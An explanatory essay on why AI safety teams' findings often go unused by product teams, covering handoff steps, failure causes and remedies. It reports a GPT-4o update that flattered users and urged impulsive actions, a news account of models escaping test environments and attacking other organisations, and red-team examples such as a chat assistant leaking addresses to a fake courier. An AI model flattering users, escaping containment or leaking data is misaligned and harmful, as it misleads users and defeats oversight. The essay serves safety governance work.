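# Getting AI safety findings used by deployment teams: failed handoffs, in-person explanation and embedded staff

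## What safety teams hand over, and what counts as using it

Companies that build AI systems usually separate the work of finding out how a system can do harm from the work of shipping it. *Safety team* here means the people who look for harms, whatever their title (responsible AI, AI ethics, trust and safety, preparedness). The *deployment team* is the product managers, engineers and designers who build, release and run a product that uses an AI model. The *handoff* is the transfer of material from the safety team to the deployment team. Users benefit from what the safety team learns only if the deployment team acts on it, so even good testing can have no effect if the handoff fails.

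OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Before launch, some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the scored tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI launched it. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full withdrawal on Monday and admitted in its account that launching had been the wrong decision.

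OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, and the research was not yet part of the launch process. The people deciding whether to launch had a written rule, a few testers' impressions and a set of good scores, and they relied on the scores.

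### Three kinds of material

A *guideline* is a general written instruction on how to build products or how they should behave that doesn't refer to a specific observed fault. The Model Spec's advice against sycophancy is an example. The recipient has to work out what the guideline means for a particular product when nobody has shown that anything is wrong with it. This is often hard. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and more than 100 of those studies described guidelines, policies and tools as too abstract for real development work.

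An *evaluation result* is a score from a test that someone can run the same way on every version of a system. For example, a new version might give abusive replies in 2% of test conversations, up from 1% in the old one. The recipient has to decide whether the score is acceptable, which is difficult unless someone has already set a threshold. Many results show no problem, but one that shows a specific safety problem becomes a *finding*.

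Red teams produce findings directly. A *red team* is a group of people who attack or provoke a system on purpose to find out how it fails, and a typical finding is that a certain way of asking gets the model to give out a recipe for explosives. The recipient has to reproduce the failure, work out how far it extends beyond the one example, and change something. What arrives can be a handful of examples or a mountain of them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises that companies and others had made public and found no standard for reporting the results. One exercise ended in a public dataset of 38,961 attacks, while three published no specific examples of harmful behaviour. (The reports that stayed inside the companies may have been fuller.)

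Findings also come from ordinary use. The sycophancy problem became one over a weekend, when OpenAI read its users' feedback.

### The path of a finding

Suppose a tester posing as a courier gets an online shop's chat assistant to reveal a customer's address. The table shows what usually happens next in a company with a working process.

| Step | Who usually does it | Where the material goes next |
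|---|---|---|
| Test | Red team or evaluation staff | Stays with the testers |
| Report | The same testers | To risk or compliance staff, or straight to the deployment team |
| Triage (how serious, how soon) | Risk staff rate severity; a product manager ranks the finding against other work | To whoever can change the system |
| Choice of mitigation | Product manager and engineers, with advice from the safety team | To the engineers who own that part of the system |
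| Fix | Engineers | Back to the testers |
| Retest | Ideally the original testers | To whoever approves the release |
| Release decision | Product leadership, sometimes with a formal release review | To users |

A safety team's material changes hands at least four times, and companies differ in how clearly they say who takes it at each point. Feffer and colleagues list questions for people who run safety tests, including who will see the report afterward, who will carry out the mitigation, how anyone will check that it works, and how people will be held to account. A company that cannot answer these questions has no clear process for acting on the report.

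Control passes from the safety team to the deployment team between triage and mitigation. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes the jobs of four practitioners at or working with one e-commerce platform. One owns the red-teaming procedures and reports to leadership on red-teaming. Another runs safety tests before release and tracks findings through tickets, quarterly reports and an outside vendor's governance software. A third rates the severity of failures against company policy. None of the four is listed as responsible for changing the product. This is a small sample from one platform, but the pattern fits a larger study. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), and concluded that they had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over mitigating them. Measuring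 a problem doesn't change anyone's plans, but mitigating it may mean dropping a feature or delaying a launch, which is the deployment team's decision.

A *mitigation* is any change to the model, product or process that reduces the harm, and usually several are possible. The shop could instruct its assistant not to reveal addresses, filter addresses out of its replies, or cut off its access to address records. The last is the most reliable, but it also stops the assistant from helping customers with their own deliveries. A company can use a quick measure while it prepares a slower one, as OpenAI did when it changed the GPT-4o system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) late on Sunday night and started the full rollback the next day.

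Some findings have no complete fix. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that engineers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software with a small code change, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known remedy. They recommend several layers of protection around the model, each of which makes an attack harder. The deployment team may not control the layer that has the problem. If the shop rents its model from another company, it can add filters but cannot retrain the model, so the finding must also be handed to that company.

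A *retest* repeats the original test on the changed system. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unfixable weakness as a class and recording each specific attack within it separately. If the tester repeats the courier story and the assistant now refuses, the shop has dealt with one attack but still doesn't know whether the assistant would refuse someone posing as a relative or a police officer. A retest should also look for side effects. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described a company-wide list of blocked terms, introduced before some public demonstrations, that broke other systems at the company.

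The release decision comes last in the table, but products often launch before some of the fixes are made. Ahlawat and colleagues found that reviewers at companies with established review procedures demanded the essential changes before release and gave lower priority to changes that would take longer. Even at these companies, the product side made the final decision. One scientist, brought in to help with a major launch at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, summed up the instructions as three months until shipping and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

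Which tests can stop a launch also matters. Before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI's blocking evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It has since promised to treat such behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good.

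### Five steps of uptake

*Uptake* means what the deployment team does with the material. It has five steps:

1. **Acknowledged.** A named person in the deployment team confirms that they have read the finding and understood it.
2. **Decided on.** Someone with authority over the product chooses to fix the problem now, to fix it by a later date, or to refuse, and records the reason.
3. **Fixed.** The mitigation is in the version that users will get.
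4. **Passed a retest.** The original test no longer produces the failure.
5. **Still fixed after the next update.** The test gives the same good result on the following version.

Delivering a report is not one of these steps, because the safety team does it. Neither is adding a number to a dashboard. At one company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, the ethics team got a fairness metric built into the platform for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Engineers could now see the metric next to the business figures. That was an achievement, but as the interviewee put it, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Other interviewees, who had worked on generative AI at different companies, said that some of the problems that dominated the news after a release had been known inside the company beforehand. Uptake had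 stopped at the first or second step.

The fifth step is needed because a fix that works in one version can disappear in the next, even if nobody changes the fix itself. OpenAI's account shows how this can happen. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and each combined many adjustments that staff had tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the April update had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the sycophancy together.

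Guidelines fit the steps less neatly because they have no original test to repeat, so someone has to write one before the fourth step is meaningful. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it.

A product team can reject a recommendation without the handoff having failed. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a generative AI product for which the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team saw that function as an exciting selling point and kept it, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The finding reached people who could act on it, and they weighed it. If they also wrote down which risk they were accepting, why, and who took responsibility, they completed the second step. The safety team can then challenge the reasoning or return to it when circumstances change.

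The scientist who told this story was frustrated by compromises made for speed, but still thought product managers should make such choices, because the model also has to be useful and affordable. The worry is that the people responsible for meeting the launch date are also deciding whether to delay the launch. A written reason lets others see this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

An answer that cites only the schedule is not a justified refusal. A New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two employees warned executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, but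 did not explain why the risk was acceptable. This was a staff warning about the testing itself, not a finding that a red team had handed to a product team, but the same distinction between answers applies.

Uptake doesn't guarantee a good decision either. OpenAI considered its testers' doubts about GPT-4o before launch, so the warning reached the second step, but the company still chose wrongly.

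### Ways of working together

Companies organise the contact between the two sides in five main ways, which differ in cost and effect:

- **Reports from a central team:** the safety team stays in its own part of the company and sends findings and guidelines to many deployment teams.
- **Liaison:** a member of the safety team is the named contact for one or more deployment teams but does not join them.
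- **Champion:** a member of the deployment team takes on safety work part-time beside the usual job.
- **Embedded staff:** safety staff work inside a deployment team day to day, for a fixed period or permanently.
- **Merged team:** the safety team becomes part of the organisation that builds the model and answers to its management.

Companies mix these arrangements and keep changing them. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about point people assigned to product teams, and about ethics teams inside product or engineering organisations. One interviewee, whose team had recently tried working closely inside several product teams, said each project had a different structure, starting point and level of access.

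### What kinds of evidence exist

Most evidence about handoffs in AI companies comes from asking people. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for learning how handoffs fail and what people have tried, but they cannot show how often handoffs fail or whether a given arrangement caused an improvement.

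They also tend to present only one side's account. Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately recruited people who worked on AI ethics, so their account of why product teams refuse things is second-hand, and many interviewees admitted they knew little about how product teams made decisions. The interviews took place from February to July 2023. Deng and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2025, say researchers have barely studied generative AI in this respect and call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

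Company accounts partly fill that gap. OpenAI's account disclosed which of its tests could block a launch and what the testers had said, which no outsider could have reconstructed. But the company chose what to disclose, and it was writing after a public embarrassment. Such an account can establish that something happened once, though it is weak evidence that the promised improvements worked.

Most measured comparisons come from other fields, chiefly medicine and software security, where specialists also depend on busy colleagues to act on their advice. A controlled trial in those fields can show that an in-person visit or a colleague embedded in the team changed what people did. Whether the effect would be as large among engineers shipping an AI product is a matter of judgement, so every such result needs the label "borrowed".

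## Why findings and guidelines go unused

When a safety team's finding leads to no change, the team usually doesn't know why. The deployment team may not have received the finding, or may not have understood what goes wrong or why it matters. It may have understood the problem but lacked the time, access, staff or authority to act on it. Or it may have been able to act but unwilling to.

An online shop's chat assistant gave a customer's address to a tester posing as a courier, and the problem could go unfixed for several reasons. The engineers may not have received the tester's report because it went to a compliance office that never forwarded it. They may have read "social engineering exposure, medium" and misunderstood it as a password problem. They may be unable to act because another team owns the address records and won't restrict them. Or the product manager may have read the conversation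 and have an engineer free, but be unwilling to put the fix ahead of a new checkout feature because her bonus depends on the feature.

Safety teams can usually tell these cases apart by asking four questions of the person who would have to make the change. Has she seen the finding? Can she explain in her own words what goes wrong and who gets hurt? If she decided today to fix it, what would stop her? If nothing would, what is she doing instead? The order matters, because nobody can be unwilling to fix a problem they have never heard of. Safety teams should ask rather than guess, and then check the answers against what actually happened, because it is easier to tell a colleague "we weren't sure what you wanted" than "we didn't want to".

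### Whose accounts these are

Most of what researchers know about the causes comes from people whose findings went unused. In 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 AI ethics practitioners for 30 to 60 minutes each, recruiting them through LinkedIn, personal networks, online groups and recommendations. Eighteen worked at five very large US companies and the other eight at three smaller ones. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners doing similar work. Both studies date from an early stage of generative AI.

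For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work on generative AI. Two of the interviews were pilots, and five of the 17 participants were university researchers. Participants were 26 on average, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. They could describe what happened to their reports, but their accounts of their managers' motives were partly inferred from hints.

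*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) covers the deployment side, combining 25 interviews with US product managers and an online survey of 303 people in product-related jobs. Most of the interviewees worked in technology companies. Only 49% of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and 24% worked in product marketing. People qualified for the survey if they used generative AI in their everyday work, so it mixes people who ship AI products with people who only use AI for tasks such as writing emails.

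None of the four studies set out to compare both sides' accounts of the same handoff, so when a safety researcher says that a product team ignored her, the product team's version is missing.

### Not received

A central safety team has to find the teams that could use its findings before it can share them. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees belonged to a team with its own product managers, engineers and designers, "but we didn't have a product", so its members had to go round the company looking for products to work on. A researcher on another new team relied on "essentially folk knowledge" to learn what needed an audit. A third interviewee's team tried to keep track of other teams' launch dates, but some teams kept theirs secret.

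Informal contacts like these are easily lost when a company reorganises or people leave. Findings kept only in one person's inbox, or shared only through one friendship between a tester and an engineer, are lost when those people leave. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, Ali and colleagues found that reorganisations destroyed the relationships that ethics staff depended on and the company's knowledge of earlier work. Ahlawat and colleagues found models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left. Some of their interviewees lost their jobs before or after the interviews. At one company, a senior ethics employee had left, and someone else was informally continuing part of the work as a volunteer.

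Sometimes the intended reader isn't looking for a report. A product manager in Smith and colleagues' study described the many teams that a product passed through before launch and concluded, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Smith and colleagues heard this mostly from people at larger, more specialised organisations, where the assumption is reasonable. But a product manager who takes the safety team's silence as approval has no reason to ask whether the testers found nothing, never tested the product, or sent their report to someone else.

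The problem gets harder when the finding has to reach another company. The maker of a general-purpose model may have no access to the user data held by a company that rents it, and that company may know little about how the maker built the model. Each has information the other needs to find or fix a fault. Deng and colleagues cite interviews by Cobbe and colleagues (2023), who used the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can no longer see who did what. There has been little research on this horizon so far.

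### Not understood

In Smith and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. Far fewer chose a lack of resources or tools (46%), training (39%) or incentives (37%). The 77% may be unreliable, because 27% of respondents ticked "none" in the same question. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both or one of the numbers is wrong. The question also asked about using generative AI responsibly in general, so the answers are better evidence about guidelines than about findings. Still, the interviews support the survey result. One product manager said that many people shipping AI features don't know what to test, why they should test it, or how to think about the ways a feature might harm someone.

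People who understand a finding often can't explain it to those who need to use it. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and engineers tend to have no training in presenting audit results to designers, managers or compliance staff. People with a background in ethics, law or design have trouble turning a policy into something an engineer can build. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review found that practitioners, even those responsible for this work, lacked some of the expertise it required. Generative AI seems to have widened this gap, because what counts as a fair answer is much less obvious when a system writes free text than when it approves or rejects a loan.

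A safety team can also mistake misunderstanding for success. According to the review, Balayn and colleagues (2023) found practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that a model was fair. A safety team checking whether people used its toolkit would have counted this as uptake.

Some teams understand the fault but see no reason to worry about it. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that many product leaders regarded ethical risks as hypothetical. Product managers are used to proposals with a number attached, and one interviewee said that describing a possible harm is "not the same as saying this can contribute 20% to our main goal metric". Past successes do little to persuade them, because nobody can count the harms that a fix prevented. A red-team finding is more persuasive than a general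 warning because the tester can show the conversation in which the assistant gives away the address. But a busy product manager still has to guess how many real customers will meet a fake courier, and may guess low.

### Not able to act

Testing often starts too late for the results to be of much use. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, 11 participants (apparently of the 15 in the main round) said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. At that stage the team can still add a filter, but fixing a weakness in the basic design means rebuilding something the company has already paid for, with the launch date approaching.

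One participant worked for an outside firm testing weather prediction software. He and his colleagues got into the back end and found that they could pause the sensors connected to the AI system. They also produced fabricated reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought these might make good social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The weakness was in the architecture, and the tester said "the defense team had no means to remediate it". If he is right, a clearer report would not have helped. The lack of a fix may also help explain why the managers stopped wanting to hear about the problem.

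Time is a problem even when the design is sound. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams worked towards goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics teams wanted to plan much further ahead. One interviewee had noticed that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end of development. In response, the interviewee concentrated on fixes a team could still make at that point and spent less time recommending slower ones, such as collecting new data. This gets something done before launch, but the choice of mitigation then depends on how much time is left.

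The usual result is a quick patch. Another interviewee, describing an emergency response to bad publicity, thought that product teams would choose "band-aid solutions" nine times out of ten when nobody from responsible AI was involved. That is only one person's estimate, but such patches are easy to miss because the ticket is marked "fixed" and the original attack no longer works. The safety team may not discover that the underlying problem remains until someone tries a different story on the assistant.

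Lack of access hinders both ethics teams and product managers. One ethics team couldn't get an interface that behaved like the real product, so it had to write its own scripts to collect the product's output. When a team tests anything less than the real system, others may object that the problem doesn't occur in production. Product managers have a similar complaint about the companies whose models they rent. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees said that even with supposedly open models he couldn't tell which biases had gone into the tuning or which values lay behind the safety measures. A manager in that position may accept a finding but be unable to work out how far the problem extends.

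It can also be unclear who is allowed to act. Safety staff, as the previous section described, control measurement much more than mitigation, and they generally assume that the product manager controls the rest. Smith and colleagues found that product managers' coworkers regard them as "gatekeepers" who decide whether an ethically doubtful feature ships. The product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders and don't exercise much independent judgement about ethics. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees thought of themselves as suppliers of information who lacked the background to make the final trade-offs. Together, the two studies suggest that a finding can easily end up between two people who each believe that the other one decides. The next section discusses how to settle this before the tests begin.

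Product managers in the survey more often reported practices that an individual can carry out without anyone's permission. 47% said they considered and protected data privacy, and 38% asked about the data or model behind a tool. Only 25% reported audits and 14% adversarial testing, which need money, specialists and usually a manager's approval.

Support from management is associated with safety work that takes more resources. After allowing for firm size and industry, Smith and colleagues found that the odds of reporting adversarial testing were about 14 times as high where the organisation had a policy on generative AI. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, that odds ratio would imply that about 43% of people with one did, which is less than 14 times the share. The estimate is based on only about 43 people who reported such testing, and it can't show that the policies caused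 it. Companies that already take testing seriously may be more likely to write policies.

### Not willing to act

Some teams could fix the problem, but their company judges them on other work. If a safety fix is in nobody's goals, it has to compete with features that are. A product manager in Smith and colleagues' study said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". According to Ren and colleagues, Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and that their work was hard to express in the metrics those companies used to set goals.

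The product manager who complained about promotions also said that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to move forward is a disaster for the company. Someone who is refused approval and not told how to get it may look unwilling when they actually don't know what to do next.

The testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed met more direct reluctance. Their opponents in an exercise are the *blue team*, who defend and repair the system. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, because that would avoid a lot of trouble later. The weather testers got the same message from the managers who stopped their attacks. If a red team loses on purpose, its report will be reassuring, and later readers will take it as evidence that the system is safe.

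Junior testers are in a weak position to resist such hints. One government project set six junior red teamers against a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another organisation's red team consisted of four part-time interns. Both cases come from one small study in one country, but the incentive behind them is fairly common, since a manager who will have to pay for the repairs has a reason to prefer a test that finds little.

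An engineer at an e-commerce company in China said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, though it evidently understood its obligations. The engineer explained that regulators rarely single out one offender when violations are widespread, so the company did not need to be safe as long as it was not the least compliant.

In disputes over ownership, by contrast, the product team may be willing to fix the problem but not want the safety team to tell it how. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described product teams that resented advice about "what's right on our platform". These teams believed, with some justification, that they knew their systems best. Some went ahead with their own mitigations without consulting anyone, and the ethics team later had to repair or rebuild them. A more forceful report is likely to make such disputes worse.

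Fixing a problem also often involves a real tradeoff. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer who wanted to improve local community content met resistance because it made up too small a part of the platform to affect the product team's main goals. Such refusals aren't always wrong, but teams that reason this way will repeatedly leave harms to small groups of users unfixed, however serious those harms are for the people affected.

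Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described three ways to get reluctant teams to act. The most effective is to cite the law. One interviewee explained that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, that overrides any amount of disagreement among executives. Safety staff can also present a fault as a product defect, or wait for a public crisis, when they have far more freedom to intervene than usual. All three approaches would suit the address leak, since it involves private data, annoys customers and would attract press coverage. They might not work for an assistant that gradually talked lonely customers into buying things they didn't need, because that might be legal and profitable, and might go unnoticed for years.

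These arguments also change what safety teams work on. Some interviewees said compliance had taken over much of their team's time, leaving little for issues such as explaining decisions to users. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". A team can have a high adoption rate for its findings because it has learned to raise only those people will accept.

### What has changed since 2019

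Companies may have since solved the problem described in the older interviews. Deng and colleagues found progress between studies from 2019 to 2022 and those since 2023. In the earlier studies, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias usually did so on their own initiative, and some found bias by accident. The later studies more often describe specialised jobs, established procedures for fairness testing, and documentation that counts towards a person's performance targets.

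Companies also use the material itself more than they used to. Before 2022, many participants in these studies had never heard of the fairness toolkits researchers showed them, but more recent participants were already using and adapting such tools. Madaio and colleagues (2024) watched data scientists and product managers rewrite items on fairness checklists to fit their team's existing tools. Earlier research had found that teams rarely used such checklists in their daily work. Several leading companies now apply responsible AI criteria when they buy or develop products, and some voluntary guidelines have become compulsory checks.

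Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people interviewed years apart. The best exception is Vaast (2025), who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023. They thought AI ethics had come to matter more in that time. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but not that products did.

Guidelines now reach more people, and more of those people know what the guidelines are for. The later of the four failures have been harder to fix. More than 120 of the studies, from 2019 to 2025, report that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Recent participants still described understaffed teams that had to work within schedules and budgets set by product groups, and start-ups had the fewest resources to spare. Large surveys and interview studies from 2024 and 2025 still report the complaint that guidelines don't fit any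 particular stage of development.

The review counts papers, not companies, so "more than 120" shows that researchers keep hearing the complaint but not how common the problem is. It's also unclear what share of the papers included participants from the United States, because the review gives it as 130 of 161 in one place and 38% in another. All nine reviewers have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and five of them work at Microsoft. Most importantly, the underlying research provides little evidence about cause and effect, since it includes 106 interview studies and only two controlled experiments.

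### How far better communication helps

A safety team whose reports go unread can partly fix this by writing better ones. A report that reaches the right engineer and explains the problem clearly removes two of the four reasons for doing nothing. But it doesn't free up an engineer to do the work, delay the launch or change what staff earn bonuses for.

The survey of product managers is weaker evidence for the communication explanation than it first appears. Respondents complained about clarity twice as often as about incentives, but they were answering a general question about responsible use, and people seldom tell a survey that they knew what to do and chose not to. Confusion may well be the main obstacle to using guidelines, but it is less likely when a finding comes with a conversation anyone can read and repeat.

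Awareness has risen since 2019, and many more teams know the tools. If lack of understanding had been the main obstacle, complaints about priority should have faded, but they haven't. This supports the same claim only weakly, because the people interviewed changed over the period and their expectations may have risen too. The individual cases also fit the claim. The managers of the weather software understood what their testers were telling them, and it made them furious. The engineers who could see a fairness metric beside their business figures could still ignore it.

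Communication can make a team more willing to act only when its unwillingness rests on a mistake. A product manager who thinks an address leak is merely embarrassing may move quickly once she learns that it breaks privacy law. The explanation works mainly because there is a penalty she wants to avoid. If she already knows and accepts the consequences, someone with authority over her has to change them.

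A wrong diagnosis can also damage relations between teams. A team that has been asking for an engineer for months will be annoyed to get a workshop on why safety matters. If a safety team complains to executives about colleagues who never received its report, those colleagues will be less helpful next time.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Practitioners recommended some of the remedies below, and the others follow from the causes they address. The interview studies can't show how well these remedies work. One finding may need several of them.

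| Failure | Cause | Sign by which it shows | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not received | No known recipient | The safety team learns of a launch when everyone else does | A named contact on each side and access to launch plans |
| Not received | Reorganisation or departures | The ticket belongs to someone who has left | Attach findings to the product and name a new owner after every reorganisation |
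| Not received | The product manager assumes that another team has approved the product | People mention an approval that nobody can produce | A visible record of what testers have and have not covered |
| Not understood | Abstract or specialised language | Engineers ask what they are supposed to do, or fix something else | A failure they can reproduce, and a conversation about it |
| Not understood | Stakes sound speculative | The team describes the fault correctly and calls it hypothetical | Evidence of who could be hurt, and of any legal duty |
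| Not able to act | Testing came too late | The team agrees and points to the launch date | Earlier testing; for the current release, a temporary measure and a date for the full fix |
| Not able to act | No access, engineers or control of the faulty part | The fix lies in another team's or company's system | Lend engineers, provide realistic test access, or send the finding to whoever controls that part |
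| Not able to act | Nobody knows who decides | Each side is waiting for the other | Agree on a decision-maker before testing |
| Not able or not willing | A quick patch replaces the real fix | The original attack fails but close variations succeed | Retest with variations and keep the finding open |
| Not willing to act | The company rewards only shipping | The fix slips from release to release while features arrive on time | Put the fix into the product team's formal goals, with support from senior leaders |
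| Not willing to act | Dispute over ownership | The product team builds its own mitigation without consulting anyone | Let the product team design the fix and the safety team test it |
| Not willing to act | Managers want a clean result | They tell testers to stop, go easy or avoid certain parts | A reporting line outside the product's management, and a release review that can refuse |

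## Agreeing before testing who must respond

Suppose the online shop's product manager learns two days before launch that the chat assistant gives out customers' addresses. The launch date gives her a strong reason to see the leak as minor, while the red team has a reason to see it as serious, because a serious finding makes the test look worthwhile. If the two teams agreed a month earlier that any leak of an address to a stranger delays a launch, they don't have to argue about whether this one should.

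Security testers already make agreements like this. Before a test starts, they and the organisation that owns the system write *rules of engagement*, which cover what the testers may attack, what kind of attacker they will imitate, and when each side will disclose, fix or publish the weaknesses found. Sinha and colleagues write that the testers must demonstrate a weakness and make a fair case for how much it matters, and the organisation must work with them on a fix and put it in place. The organisation also states in advance what evidence its engineers need, such as a report or a demonstration.

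AI red teams seem to do less of this. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming, none of which reported an agreement stage before the attacks. But companies may make such agreements without publishing them.

### What to settle

Each product needs one named person responsible for responding to its safety findings. If a whole team is named instead, each member can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. The named person must be able to assign an engineer to the fix, though they don't have to write it themselves, and needs a deputy for holidays. Smith and colleagues found people at each level assuming that someone else decides. Naming one person stops this, provided that person has agreed to the role.

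The teams should then rate types of failure before anyone has found an example. The rating depends on how badly a failure hurts someone, how many people it could hurt, and how easily a user or attacker could trigger it. Sinha and colleagues similarly recommend that security teams estimate the value of what an AI system protects and the likelihood of an attack before they start testing it. The shop might end up with the table below. The deadlines in the table are only examples, and a hospital would want different ones.

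| Level | Example at the shop | Owner replies within | Owner decides within | Effect on the launch | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Anyone who asks can get any customer's address | 4 hours | 1 day | Blocks it; a live product loses the feature | Chief executive |
| High | A plausible courier story gets an address | 1 working day | 3 working days | Blocks it | Head of the division |
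| Medium | The assistant reveals a customer's delivery day | 3 working days | 2 weeks | Goes ahead, with a date for the fix | Product manager, with a written reason |
| Low | The assistant refuses politely but gives a confusing reason | 1 week | Next planning round | None | Product manager |

The two deadlines cover the first two steps of uptake. The teams also need to agree on what happens if the owner doesn't respond, or a busy owner can refuse a finding by not opening it. A sensible default is to escalate missed deadlines to the owner's manager and keep a blocked launch blocked.

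The safety team needs deadlines too. If a retest takes three weeks, a deployment team that fixed the leak in a day still misses its launch, and will be less keen to cooperate next time. For weaknesses with no complete fix, the deadline should apply to adding extra layers of protection, with a later date for reviewing the weakness.

Anyone who accepts a risk should rank above the people whose bonuses depend on the launch date, at least for the two blocking levels. This takes up senior people's time, which is partly intentional, because a product manager who has to ask the chief executive for permission to launch with a known leak will usually look for a fix first.

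A written refusal needs a reason, the name of the person who accepted the risk, and a date when that acceptance expires. Companies already keep such records for other purposes. A product manager told Smith and colleagues about an internal tool where staff log every request for data, including the data's licence terms and how it was collected. Once the company approves a request, its number goes into the product's record, where security, compliance or accounting staff can look it up. Companies could record findings the same way.

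The records also show whether anyone takes the thresholds seriously. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a bias metric crosses its threshold and the company approves the update anyway. If that happens every month, either the threshold is set at the wrong level or nobody thinks it matters.

Finally, the safety team needs a way to appeal. It could have, say, two working days to take a refusal to someone senior to the person who made it, and at the blocking levels the launch would wait for the answer. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees mostly relied on sympathetic executives and managers, who pushed for mitigations even when product leaders objected. That informal support depends on those people staying in their roles.

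### What AI companies have tried

Several of the AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had stopped relying on goodwill. They assigned named contacts to product teams, drew up consultancy and working agreements, and set joint key performance indicators, the targets companies commonly use to judge a team. The interviewees said these arrangements helped establish what each side could expect and made product teams engage more consistently, but there are no before-and-after figures for these effects.

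Shared targets address the complaint that safety work is in nobody's goals. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend putting them into the product team's official goal-setting system, since a separate list of safety goals is easy to ignore. A product manager in Smith and colleagues' study made a similar point. He said managers have to tell staff that the company will measure them partly on responsible AI, because otherwise everyone looks at their existing targets, which are about growth and speed.

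The survey by Smith and colleagues gives this some support. Respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to report audits, bias testing and adversarial testing, but not significantly more likely to report protecting data privacy, which they could do by themselves. Leadership commitment was associated with about 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of each practice. Like the survey's figures on policies, these results can't show whether the incentives and commitment came before the practices. Smith and colleagues also say that delaying a launch needs incentives from the organisation, but the survey's list of practices didn't include delays.

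A badly chosen target can make things worse. If both teams are judged by how many findings they close, the safety team has a reason to raise ones that are easy to close, and the deployment team has a reason to patch them superficially. The share of high-severity findings that pass a retest by the deadline would be harder to game.

Some companies went further and introduced a release review, a check before launch at which someone can demand changes or refuse the release. Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that these reviews were optional at first. One remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. Later, with support from leadership, the reviews became compulsory. The optional period gave ethics staff time to work out a decent procedure and product teams time to get used to it, but it presumably also let some products launch without review.

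A mature review has several checkpoints, each with specific people who must give approval. The product team submits risk assessments, test scores and benchmark comparisons, and the requirements depend partly on who will get the release. Senior leaders at some companies read these documents closely, questioned the evaluation criteria and pointed out possible cherry-picking. When the product team couldn't fix everything in time, the two sides spread the mitigations over several releases.

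Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that support from senior leaders matters more for procedures like these than for technical tools. Two willing teams can install a fairness metric on their own, but they can't require everyone else to go through a review. Reviews gave ethics staff more bargaining power but not ownership of the product.

### Legal duties as leverage

A legal duty can settle several of these questions at once, because it sets a penalty and no product manager can waive it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that some companies had created teams to document models or make ad delivery fairer because legislation required it or soon might. If a lawyer confirms that the shop's address leak breaks privacy law, the teams will spend little time debating whether its severity is "high" or "medium".

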